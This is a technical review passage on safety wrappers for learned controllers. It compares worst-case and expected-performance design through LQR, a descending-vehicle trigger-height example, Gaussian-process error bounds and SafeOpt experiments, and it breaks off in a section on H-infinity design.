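# Worst-case and expected-performance design of safety wrappers for learned controllers

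## What a safety wrapper is and what the two designs promise

A safety wrapper checks each command a controller sends to a machine, passes the safe ones, and replaces the rest with its own. Engineers add wrappers to controllers they cannot prove safe in advance. Learned controllers, which are developed from data or by trial and error and are often neural networks, are a prominent example. Control theorists usually call a wrapper a safety filter, and aerospace engineers call it run time assurance.

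A wrapper can recognise a dangerous command only by predicting its effects, which requires a mathematical model of the machine. No model is exact. In worst-case design, also called minimax design, the engineer specifies a set of possible machines and chooses the wrapper whose largest loss over that set is smallest. In expected-performance design, the engineer puts a probability distribution over possible machines and chooses the wrapper whose average loss is smallest. Each method's guarantee depends on the real machine being among those the engineer modelled, and the hard question for both is how much of the guarantee still holds when it is not.

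The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 fighter is a safety wrapper already in service. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same arrangement works when the controller is a neural network instead of a pilot.

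### The loop of plant, controller and wrapper

Control engineers call the machine itself the plant, to keep it apart from any model of it. The plant has a state: the list of numbers, such as position, speed and heading, that together with the commands still to come determines how it will move. A model of the plant is then a rule of the form

$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t),$$

where x is the state and u the command. Feedback means that the controller chooses each command after measuring the state, so that it can correct errors as they appear. A disturbance is a push on the plant that no controller commanded, such as wind or a shifting load.

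In each control cycle, sensors deliver the state and the learned controller computes a desired command. The wrapper receives both and sends an actual command to the plant. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the wrapper into a fallback policy (a control rule that can keep the plant safe), a monitor that checks whether the desired command preserves safety, and an intervention scheme that overrides the command when the monitor flags it.

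The simplest wrapper in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues takes a few lines of code. It computes the state that the desired command would produce one step ahead. If that state lies inside a safe set, the wrapper passes the command, and if not, it sends the backup command. The wrapper's safety depends on this set, which is smaller than the set of states that break no rule. It contains only states from which the backup controller can avoid a violation forever without leaving the set. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because braking can no longer prevent a crash.

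The guarantee follows by induction. The plant starts in the safe set. At every step, the wrapper applies either the desired command, if the monitor has checked that it keeps the plant in the set, or the backup command, which keeps the plant there because of how the engineer defined the set. The plant therefore never leaves the set. The scheme's main attraction is that this argument doesn't depend on the learned controller. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, verifying the wrapper gets no harder when the controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat the work after retraining the controller.

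Engineers vary the scheme in how the wrapper checks for safety and how it intervenes. They can compute the safe set beforehand, or they can have the wrapper simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state in every cycle, as Auto GCAS does, and intervene when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. Simulation copes better with complicated plants, but its forecasts grow more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach. To intervene, the wrapper can simply switch to the backup. This interferes least in principle, though Wang and colleagues warn that it can produce chatter, a rapid flipping between the two commands, when the controller keeps pushing the plant towards the boundary. The wrapper can instead solve a small optimisation problem in each cycle to find the safe command closest to the desired one, which gives a smoother correction.

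A learned controller can work without a model, because trial and error can produce a rule that maps states to good commands without describing how the plant responds to them. A wrapper needs a model because harm comes later than the command that causes it. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car whose steering angle is wrong for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road, but it may already be unable to avoid leaving it. Waiting for the violation would be too late, so the wrapper has to predict where a command would take the plant and whether the backup could still keep it safe from there. All three families of filter that the paper reviews rely on a model for this, while the desired command may come from a hand-designed controller, a learned one or a human operator.

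Some methods that seem to need no model of the plant are still likely to rely on one in practice. Wang and colleagues recommend learning the monitor by trial and error when the engineer has no equations for the plant and can only send it commands and observe the result. But a monitor learns which states are dangerous by visiting them, and few engineers will allow that on the real machine. The training will probably take place in a simulator, which is itself a model.

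*Human-AI Safety* (2024) shows how much a wrapper depends on prediction. Its safety theorem holds for any fallback policy, as long as the monitor can accurately predict whether that policy will succeed. If the fallback is poor, the wrapper has to intervene often and confine the plant to a small region, but the plant stays safe unless the prediction is poor too. *Physical AI* (2026) also requires fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective commands that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Hobbs and colleagues state that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. The wrapper therefore removes the need to prove the learned controller safe, which nobody could do, but requires proof that the plant model is accurate enough.

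### Stability, LQR and LQG

A backup controller can be very simple. On the F-16, Auto GCAS has a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. The standard backup controllers for holding a machine near a set point come from linear control theory, as does much of the vocabulary for comparing designs.

A resting point of a plant is stable if a small push causes only a small excursion. Engineers usually want a stronger form of stability, in which the plant also returns to rest. Some plants, such as a pendulum balanced upright, are unstable on their own and become stable only under feedback. A stable plant can still be unsafe, since it can swing past a limit on its way back to rest. But stability helps in building a safe set. Around a stable point there are regions that the plant, under its controller, never leaves, and any such region that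 fits inside the limits is a safe set.

The linear-quadratic regulator, LQR, is the basic design. It assumes a linear plant,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

in which A and B are known matrices and w is random noise with mean zero. The engineer charges each step a cost that adds the squared deviation from the set point to the squared effort of the command, with weights of the engineer's choosing. The rule that minimises the average of this cost is u = −Kx: multiply the measured state by a matrix K, which one computes from A, B and the weights. A convenient feature, which *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out, is that noise raises the achievable cost without changing how the controller should choose its commands.

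Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control covers the case of noisy sensors. A Kalman filter estimates the state by blending the model's prediction with each new measurement, and the controller multiplies that estimate by the same K. *Neural optimal feedback control with local learning rules* (2021) gives the formulas.

Wabersich and colleagues used LQR as the backup in a simulated wrapper for an upright pendulum. The pendulum weighed 2 kg and was 1 m long, its motor could apply at most 3 newton-metres, and its angle had to stay within 0.3 radians of vertical. To try to break these limits, they made the desired command swing between full torque in each direction for six seconds. The wrapper kept the pendulum within the limits throughout, but with a lot of chatter. The safe set that the LQR backup could certify covered only a small part of the permitted states, so the wrapper intervened far earlier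 than was physically necessary.

LQR and LQG both minimise an average over noise alone, treating A and B as exactly right. An engineer who uses them with A and B estimated from data is relying on certainty equivalence, which means designing as if the estimated model were true. The two criteria below avoid that assumption.

### The two criteria

Let θ denote whatever is unknown about the plant and K the design under consideration. K might be a gain matrix, a whole wrapper with its backup, or a single number such as the height at which the wrapper intervenes. The loss from using design K on plant θ is J(K, θ). If the plant is noisy, J is the average loss over the noise, with θ held fixed. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) defines a controller's expected cost this way, with the dynamics as a fixed input.

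The loss can vary enormously with θ. *Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Bounded Multiplicative Regret* (2021) considers a controller that has to hold a particle near the origin of a line. The particle drifts at a rate of a times its distance from the origin, with noise added. When a is large and positive, the particle drifts away from the origin, and even the best strategy for a known a has an expected loss roughly proportional to a. When a is large and negative, the particle returns on its own, and the loss shrinks like 1/|a|. An engineer who does not know a needs a way to summarize the losses across all possible values of a in one number.

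Worst-case design takes the highest point of the curve:

$$K_{\text{wc}} = \arg\min_{K}\ \sup_{\theta \in \Theta}\ J(K,\theta).$$

Here Θ is the model set, the collection of plants for which the engineer claims the guarantee, and "sup" is the least upper bound, in most cases simply the maximum. Expected-performance design takes the average:

$$K_{\text{ep}} = \arg\min_{K}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big[J(K,\theta)\big].$$

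Here p(θ | D) is the posterior, the probability distribution over plants that the engineer gets by updating the prior, the initial distribution, on the data D.

The worst-case promise is that the loss is at most the minimised supremum if the plant is in the model set. This bound holds for each member of the set separately, so it requires no assumption about which members are likely. When J is an average over noise, the bound applies to that average, and a single run can have a higher loss. To cover every run, the engineer must also put the disturbances in the set. For example, the robust filters of Wabersich and colleagues keep the plant safe for every modelling error within a stated set. H-infinity design applies the same idea to linear plants, with the amplification of disturbance energy as the loss.

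The expected-performance promise is that the design has a stated average loss and that no other design has a lower one. The average is taken over the plants the prior allows, weighted by how well each fits the data, so it guarantees nothing about a particular run or plant. A design can have an excellent average by doing slightly better on many plausible plants and terribly on a few implausible ones. If the real plant is one of those few, the promise is still true but doesn't help the plant's owner. Repeating the run doesn't usually average out the bad luck, because the probability usually expresses ignorance about a plant that stays the same from run to run.

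Many published filters that use probabilities impose a chance constraint instead of minimising an average. A chance constraint requires the plant to respect its limits with at least a stated probability. In *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021) prove that, with a filter that learns its model while it operates, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the filter's optimisation problem has a solution and that bounds are known on the noise covariance, the size of the plant's parameters and the range of states and commands. The guarantee covers one step at a time. With δ = 0.01, the permitted failure probabilities add up to 1 over a hundred steps, so the sum gives no guarantee for the run as a whole.

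### A vehicle that has to stop in time

A small example shows what the criteria do. A vehicle descends towards the ground at 2 m/s under a learned controller. The wrapper has one backup command, full thrust, and the engineer has one number to choose, the trigger height h at which the wrapper applies it. Full thrust decelerates the vehicle at 5 − d m/s², where d is an unknown constant downward disturbance: an error in the vehicle's mass, say, or a weak engine. A body moving at speed v with deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the vehicle needs

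$$\frac{4}{2(5-d)} = \frac{2}{5-d}\ \text{metres}.$$

The same formula gives the boundary of the safe set in a standard example from Hobbs and colleagues, in which a spacecraft or car moves in a straight line towards an obstacle.

An engineer who assumes d = 0 sets the trigger at 2/5 = 0.40 m. One who knows only that |d| ≤ 2 uses the worst case, which is d = 2 because the stopping distance increases with d, and sets the trigger at 2/3 ≈ 0.67 m. If the engineer's uncertainty about d is instead described by a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8, then d is below 1.645 × 0.8 ≈ 1.32 with 95% probability, and a trigger at 2/3.68 ≈ 0.54 m covers all those cases.

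That 5% describes the engineer's uncertainty about which vehicle this is, not the share of descents on which it crashes. The disturbance d is constant, so with a trigger of 0.54 m, a vehicle with d = 1.5, which needs 0.57 m, hits the ground on every descent, while a vehicle with d = 1 never does. If the manufacturer's vehicles vary in this way, 5% is also the share of the fleet that would crash on every descent.

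These heights don't account for delay. If the wrapper runs ten times a second, the rate Hobbs and colleagues use in their simulations, the vehicle descends 0.2 m between checks, which is most of the difference between 0.40 m and 0.67 m. A real wrapper would need a buffer added to every height given here.

A chance constraint fixes the probability of a crash without assigning the crash a penalty. The expected-performance criterion requires one, so let each metre of trigger height carry a penalty of 1 and a crash a penalty of L. Height is penalised because a higher trigger means earlier intervention, which can interfere with the pilot. In the development of Auto GCAS, the requirement to prevent collisions ranked third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system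 off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and started the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery counts as free of nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

The vehicle crashes if 2/(5 − d) exceeds h, that is, if d exceeds 5 − 2/h. The expected cost of a trigger height h is therefore

$$h + L\left[1 - \Phi(z)\right], \qquad z = \frac{5 - 2/h}{0.8},$$

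where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising the trigger by a centimetre costs 0.01 and lowers the probability of a crash a little. The best height is the one at which the reduction, multiplied by L, is worth exactly what the centimetre costs. In symbols, with φ for the normal density, L φ(z) · 2.5/h² = 1. Solving this numerically for three values of L gives the last three rows of the table.

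| How the engineer sets the trigger | Trigger height | Largest d at which the vehicle stops in time | Crash probability under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume d = 0 | 0.40 m | 0 | 50% |
| 95% confidence | 0.54 m | 1.3 | 5% |
| Worst case, \|d\| ≤ 2 | 0.67 m | 2.0 | 0.6% |
| Expected cost, L = 1 | 0.54 m | 1.3 | 5.7% |
| Expected cost, L = 10 | 0.67 m | 2.0 | 0.6% |
| Expected cost, L = 100 | 0.81 m | 2.5 | 0.08% |

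Averaging can be bolder or more careful than designing for the worst case, depending on the penalty L that the engineer assigns to a crash. In the table, the expected-cost trigger is lower than the worst-case trigger when L is below about 10.1, equal to it when L is about 10.1, and higher when L is above that.

The worst-case trigger barely depends on L, the loss assigned to a crash. Under the minimax formula with the same loss function, any trigger below 0.67 m lets some vehicle in the set crash, so its worst loss is at least L. A trigger of 0.67 m has a worst loss of 0.67, so it is the minimax choice whenever L is greater than 0.67. This may help an engineer who cannot decide on an exact value for L. It also means that all the caution in the design comes from the bound of 2 on d.

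Minimising expected cost can produce an absurd wrapper if the crash loss L is poorly chosen. With L = 0.5, the best policy is never to trigger, because a certain crash has a cost of 0.5, while the best sensible trigger, at about 0.49 m, has an expected cost of 0.55 including the remaining risk. Choosing a confidence level also implies a value for L. The 95% trigger minimises expected cost at L = 1.14, so on these numbers an engineer who picks 95% because it is customary has implicitly valued a crash at little more than a metre of height. The loss is also crude because it ignores impact speed. The vehicle with d = 1.5 and a 0.54 m trigger touches down at about half a metre per second, yet this incurs the same loss L as an impact at full speed.

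The 0.81 m trigger has less evidence behind it than the others. It protects the vehicle up to a disturbance of about 2.5, more than three standard deviations from the mean. The crash probability that justifies not setting the trigger higher is less than one in a thousand, so an engineer would have to measure more than a thousand vehicles to expect to find one that far from the mean. That probability comes almost entirely from the assumption that d is normal, and a distribution with the same standard deviation but heavier tails would require a different height. The worst-case trigger depends just as much on the bound of 2, since a vehicle with d = 2.5 needs 0.80 m and would crash.

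## Building the model set or the prior from data

The trigger heights for the descending vehicle followed from a number that the engineer supplied, either a bound of 2 on the disturbance d or a standard deviation of 0.8 for d. In practice, such numbers come from physics, test data and judgement. How much the data can contribute depends on how the engineer describes what is unknown.

### Intervals, frequency bounds and ellipsoids

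The simplest way to describe the model set is with an interval for each physical parameter. The engineer writes down the equations of motion and uses manufacturers' tolerances or bench tests to set a lowest and a highest value for the mass, thrust and drag. The model set contains every combination of values in these intervals. Intervals are easy to explain and check, but the set includes combinations that never occur, such as the highest mass with an empty fuel tank. The equations also stay fixed, so if the real vehicle has a flexible leg or a slow engine valve that they leave out, no choice of parameters will reproduce its behavior.

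Control engineers cover missing dynamics with an error bound that varies with frequency. A stable linear plant driven by a sine wave settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled and shifted in time, and the complex number P(jω) records the scaling and the shift at frequency ω. The engineer picks a nominal model P₀ and admits every plant of the form

$$P(j\omega) = P_0(j\omega)\,\big(1 + W(j\omega)\,\Delta(j\omega)\big), \qquad |\Delta(j\omega)| \le 1 \ \text{for all } \omega.$$

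Here Δ is an unknown stable system whose H-infinity norm is at most 1, and |W| is the largest relative error the engineer allows at each frequency. The H-infinity norm of a stable linear system is the largest factor by which the system can amplify an input signal, where a signal's size is the square root of its energy.

Suppose the engine responds up to 0.1 seconds late and the nominal model ignores the delay. A delay of τ seconds causes a relative error of 2|sin(ωτ/2)| at frequency ω. For a 0.1-second delay, the error is 10% at 1 radian per second, 100% at about 10.5 and 200% at about 31. The weight W has to lie above this curve, so the set allows only small errors for slow motions but very large ones for fast motions. Where |W| exceeds 1, the set includes plants that respond in the opposite direction to the model. To choose W from data, engineers measure the frequency response of several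 machines, or of one machine under several conditions, and set W above the largest deviation from the model at each frequency, though untested conditions can still produce a larger one.

If the plant is linear and only its coefficients are unknown, least squares provides both an estimate and a region around it. Let y be the next value of one state variable, z the list of current states and commands, and θ the p unknown coefficients, so that y = θᵀz plus noise of variance σ_w². Then

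$$\hat\theta = V^{-1}\sum_t z_t y_t, \qquad V = \sum_t z_t z_t^{\top},$$

$$\big\{\theta : (\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top} V (\theta-\hat\theta) \le \sigma_w^2\, \chi^2_{p,\,1-\delta}\big\}.$$

The last line describes an ellipsoid that contains the true coefficients with probability 1 − δ. Its size depends on a chi-squared quantile, which is 5.99 for two coefficients at 95% probability. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the tests exercised and long in the others. If the engineer fits a thrust coefficient and a constant disturbance to tests in which the thrust never changed, the data cannot separate the two, and the region extends to infinity in one direction.

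The formula is exact if the noise is normal with known variance and the engineer fixed every z in advance. In a running plant, each state depends on the noise from earlier steps, so the stated probability is approximately right only for long records. The usual versions for short records add a term that depends on an upper bound on the size of the true coefficients. The engineer has to know this bound beforehand, as Farokhi and colleagues assumed for their learning filter.

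### Gaussian processes for what the equations leave out

An ellipsoid still presupposes the form of the equations. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, review a more flexible description, in which the engineer keeps a nominal model from physics and learns only the remainder:

$$x_{t+1} = f_{\text{nom}}(x_t,u_t) + B_d\, g(x_t,u_t) + v_t.$$

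The function f_nom is known, the matrix B_d determines which state variables the error enters, v is noise, and g is the unknown residual. For a robot arm, g would include errors in the moments of inertia and the effects of contact with surrounding objects. If the state is measured exactly, the engineer can obtain a noisy measurement of g at every step of operation by subtracting the nominal prediction from the state the plant reached.

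To learn g, the engineer can use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite list of points are jointly normal. A kernel k(z, z′) specifies the prior covariance between the values of g at two points. The common squared-exponential kernel is exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which the function's values stay similar. With a prior mean of zero and N measurements collected in a vector y, the posterior mean and variance are

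$$\mu_N(z) = k_N(z)^{\top}\big(K_N + \sigma_w^2 I\big)^{-1} y,$$

$$\sigma_N^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_N(z)^{\top}\big(K_N + \sigma_w^2 I\big)^{-1} k_N(z).$$

The matrix K_N contains the kernel values between all pairs of data points, and the vector k_N(z) contains those between z and each data point. The error bar σ_N shrinks near the data and returns to its prior width far from it, where the mean also returns to zero, so the prediction there is that of the nominal model alone.

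The measured values y appear in the posterior mean but not in the posterior variance. Once the engineer has fixed the kernel and the noise level, the error bars depend only on where the measurements were taken, so they stay just as narrow when the measurements are far from the model's predictions. This is one way a posterior can have a small variance even though the model is wrong.

### Credible regions and confidence regions

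Suppose d is the only unknown, and the engineer tests the descending vehicle four times. Each test measures d with a normal error of standard deviation 1 m/s², and the readings average 1 m/s². The 95% confidence interval is 1 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or 0.02 to 1.98. Combining the same readings with the earlier prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8, gives a posterior with mean 0.72 and standard deviation 0.42, and a 95% credible interval of −0.11 to 1.55. A wrapper that covers values of d up to the top of the confidence interval triggers at 0.66 m, compared with 0.58 m for the credible interval.

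The two 95% figures mean different things. Given the prior and these readings, d lies in the credible interval with 95% probability. For the confidence interval, 95% means that if the engineer repeated the four tests many times on one vehicle, 95% of the resulting intervals would contain its true disturbance, whatever the value of d. Credible intervals don't have this guarantee. They would contain the true value only 77% of the time for a vehicle with d = 2, because the prior pulls the estimate towards zero, and about 98% of the time for one with d = 0. If the disturbances across a fleet follow the prior, the average is exactly 95%, so the Bayesian engineer gets a narrower interval with the same average reliability.

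For a Gaussian process, the region is a band around the posterior mean. To support a safety argument, the band must contain the whole function, not just its value at one point. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, prove a Bayesian guarantee that if g is drawn from the prior, the band contains it everywhere in the region of interest with probability at least 1 − δ. They bound the error on a grid of M points by √(2 ln(M/δ)) times σ_N, then add a margin for the gaps between points, based on a limit on the function's slope. With 1,000 grid points and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 4.8.

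Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that safe control needs the frequentist kind of region, because the plant is one fixed system and the controller must work for every member of a set that contains it. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise, |g(z) − μ_N(z)| ≤ β_N σ_N(z) for all points z and all sample sizes N, where

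$$\beta_N = B + R\sqrt{\ln\det\big(K_N + \bar\lambda I\big) - 2\ln\delta}.$$

R bounds the size of the noise, and λ̄ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance used in the regression. B is an upper bound on the norm of g in the kernel's function space (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space).

### The bound that data cannot supply

The kernel's function space consists of weighted sums of kernel bumps, and the limits of such sums. For a sum g = Σ αᵢ k(·, zᵢ), the squared norm is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). The norm limits how sharply the function can vary. With the squared-exponential kernel, a function that equals +1 at one point and −1 at another has a norm of at least √(2/(1 − k)), where k is the kernel value between the two points. This minimum is 1.4 when the points are three length scales apart, 2.3 at one length scale, and 20 at a tenth of a length scale. The norm also limits height, since with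 this kernel a function of norm B stays between −B and B.

The same calculation shows why measurements cannot provide B. Two readings three length scales apart are compatible with a function of norm 1.4, but also with one that oscillates between them and has a much larger norm. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that the smoothest function through finitely many exact data points has a norm no larger than the true one. Data therefore give a lower bound on the norm, while the safety guarantee requires an upper bound.

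Wenzel and colleagues estimate the function's norm by extrapolation. They sample the function ever more densely, record how the squared norm of the smoothest interpolant grows as the largest gap h shrinks, fit a curve c − c′h^b, and take √c as the estimate. Their theory requires exact samples at safe points and a function somewhat smoother than it must be to belong to the space. It covers kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn family, but not the squared exponential. An engineer can meet these conditions when approximating a controller whose output can be computed on demand, but a plant with process noise does not meet them. The extrapolation also works only if the samples are dense enough for the trend to have settled.

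Other recent methods assume the bound. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) requires a known bound for each component of the dynamics, and *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) requires one for the model error. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight band for bounded noise, but this band also applies only to functions in the kernel's space.

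A Bayesian engineer needs the prior instead of B, and the two assumptions are nearly incompatible. Scampicchio and colleagues note that a function drawn from a Gaussian process lies outside the kernel's function space with probability one. Lederer and colleagues point out that, for the squared-exponential kernel, this space contains only analytic functions, which are extremely smooth, while the draws range over the continuous functions. An engineer who takes the prior literally therefore cannot name a finite B, because any finite B assumes that the function belongs to a class to which the prior gives probability zero.

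### Testing the customary error bars

Many engineers replace β_N with a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested what this does to SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying settings and measuring their performance. SafeOpt must never try a setting that performs below a threshold, so it starts from one known to be safe and adds others only when the lower edge of the error band, less an allowance for the function's slope, stays above the threshold. A wrapper that judges commands by a learned error band takes the same kind of risk.

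They first tested the band on its own, with a scaling factor of 2. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 on the interval from −2 to 2 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points from each. On average, the band failed to contain the whole function for 2,727 of a function's 10,000 data sets. This is unsurprising because the formula for β_N starts with the norm and so requires a factor of at least 10 here.

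The failures were very unevenly spread, with a standard deviation of 3,882, larger than the mean. The set-up probably explains some of this, because the data points all came from between 0 and 1. Over most of the interval, the band was therefore close to its prior width in every repetition, and a given function either fitted inside it or did not.

The next test ran SafeOpt itself, with 20 trials per run and 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions of norm 10. In the table, a final performance of 0% means the safety threshold, and 100% means the function's maximum.

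| How the algorithm judged safety | Runs that did not get started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Slope limit only | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

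With the norm bound set to a quarter of its true value and δ set to 1%, the algorithm broke the limit in 0.859% of runs on average, but in 13% of runs on the worst function. The confidence guarantee applies to each function separately, so the 13% rate violates it. A test on a random mixture of functions that reported only the average would have missed this.

The functions were synthetic and came from the same kernel that the algorithm used. The percentages therefore show that the usual factor can fail even when the kernel is correct, but they do not predict how often a real machine would be harmed.

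### A slope limit instead of a norm

The last row of the table is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). It assumes that the function's value changes by at most L per unit of distance and that no measurement is wrong by more than E. If a trial at x gave the reading y, then the true performance at another setting x′ is at least

$$y - E - L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

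LoSBO permits x′ only if this number is at or above the safety threshold. This rule works because the true value at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ can lower it by at most L times the distance. If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, whatever kernel the engineer chose. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so its error bars can be too narrow without making a trial unsafe. In the tests, overly narrow error bars seem to have helped LoSBO find better settings.

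The same reasoning can bound a plant's residual dynamics. Suppose a vehicle's drag error at 2 m/s is measured as 1.0 m/s², accurate to within 0.2 m/s², and the error changes by at most 0.5 m/s² for each additional metre per second. The error at 3 m/s is then at most 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 m/s².

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue for slope limits because physics or a detailed simulation can sometimes provide a reliable bound on the slope, whereas ordinary engineering knowledge cannot at present provide one on the norm. The experiments don't test this claim, because the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%. The absence of unsafe runs therefore confirms the proof but doesn't show that an engineer would know L. Estimating L from trials on the machine doesn't solve this problem, because those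 trials would already have to be safe. The guarantee also requires bounded noise, which excludes normally distributed noise, and nobody has proved that LoSBO always finds the best setting it could safely reach.

### Which kernel errors are harmless

The norm bound is defined for a particular kernel, and the engineer rarely knows the right one. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) show that errors in the length scale matter mainly when it is too long. With the squared-exponential kernel, a length scale that is too long may give a function space that excludes the true function, while one that is too short still gives a space that contains it, because shorter length scales allow rougher functions.

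They tested both errors on 50 random functions with 10,000 data sets each. When the true length scale was 0.5 and the regression used 0.2, the band contained the function every time. When the true length scale was 0.2 and the regression used 0.5, the band failed more often than the permitted rate δ for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1, and for 13 at δ = 0.0001. These failures appeared only when they built the test functions from an orthonormal basis of the function space. They found none with the more usual method, which adds up random kernel functions, so a simulation study that uses only that method can miss the problem.

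The paper slightly overstates the guarantee for a short length scale by presenting it as holding without change, because the same function has a different norm under a different kernel. A single bump with norm 1 at length scale 0.5 has a norm of about 1.36 at length scale 0.2, and in one dimension the norm can grow by up to the square root of the ratio of the length scales, here 1.58. The engineer therefore needs to state B for the kernel in use. A length scale that is too short also widens the band between data points, which hurts performance but not safety.

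In the 2024 experiments, SafeOpt again made unsafe trials when its Matérn kernel had a length scale four times too long, even with the correct norm. The reported rates are inconsistent, however, because the rate over all runs (12.57%) is higher than the rate for the worst function (9.43%). With the right length scale, using a squared-exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance.

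Fiedler and colleagues also derive a wider band for engineers who can bound the largest difference between the assumed and the true kernel. In their tests, this band contained every function, but its average width was about 95. The functions they illustrate have norm 2 and therefore stay between −2 and 2, so a band that wide is useless for control.

In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) treat the length scale as uncertain. They put a prior on it, find a range that contains most of its posterior probability, and take the error bars from the shortest value in that range, with a larger scaling factor. Engineers usually choose the length scale that makes the data most probable. With few data, however, long and short length scales can explain the measurements almost equally well, and the chosen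 value may be too long.

The factor their theorem requires was too large to be practical, so they ran their tests with the scaling parameter set to 2, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover. On 850 measurements from a robot arm, the ordinary error band missed 98% of the test points and theirs missed 8%. With 10,000 measurements, the figures were 97% and 1%. On 450 house prices, the share of missed points fell only from 48% to 35%.

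Frequentist theory has no direct counterpart to this method because it has no probability distribution with which to narrow the range of length scales. Capone and colleagues consider this a strong argument for the Bayesian approach. Wenzel and colleagues reply, in effect, that a random function is often the wrong description of a plant that is fixed but unknown. The Bayesian method has the advantage of using the data to limit the length scale, but its guarantee then depends on a prior over length scales as well as one over functions.

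### How large to make the set

Nobody can read the right bound off the data, but choosing a very large one can keep the algorithm from starting at all. In the SafeOpt table, 30% of runs did not get started with the correct norm bound, and 68% did not with twice that bound. The runs were safe largely because the algorithm could certify so few settings. Similarly, a wrapper with too large a model set overrides commands that would have been harmless on the real plant, because some other plant in the set would have crashed.

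More data can shrink the model set without weakening the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) simulated a mass on a spring with an unknown friction-like force, initially known only to lie between −7 and 7. After learning the force from 100 measurements, a controller that plans several steps ahead could use a much larger range of states while still respecting its limits with 99.9% probability. Proving a tighter error bound can have a similar effect without new data. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares three error bounds in the same safe controller, whose success rate depended on the bound used.

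Without new data or a better proof, a safer model set leaves the learned controller less freedom. Checking the model against new measurements can show that the set is too small, but not that it is large enough. For the descending vehicle, a disturbance bound of 2 gives a trigger height of 0.67 m, and a bound of 4 raises it to 2 m. A bound of 4.8 raises it to 10 m, so the learned controller would never control a vehicle that starts its descent at 8 m. At a bound of 5, the set includes a vehicle that full thrust cannot slow, so no trigger height is safe for every vehicle in the set.

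## Designing a wrapper for the worst case

Once engineers have a model set, they need a backup controller and a rule for intervening that work for every plant in it. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, treat this problem as central to control theory. For linear plants, H-infinity design nearly solves it, and a wrapper can use the resulting controller as its backup. But H-infinity design ignores limits on the state and the command, so engineers who need to enforce those limits use other minimax methods, chiefly Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, robust control barrier functions and tube-based predictive control.

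### The norm of a feedback loop

The H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which a stable linear system amplifies a signal, is also the peak of the system's frequency response. Lecture notes from KTH in Stockholm (2010) explain this using the fact that a signal's energy is the sum of the energies of the sine waves that make it up. If the system amplifies no sine wave by more than γ, it cannot amplify any combination of them by more than γ. When γ is the peak value, the system amplifies an input close enough to a sine wave at the peak frequency by almost exactly γ.

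A plant with one state variable is enough to show the method:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x + u + w.$$

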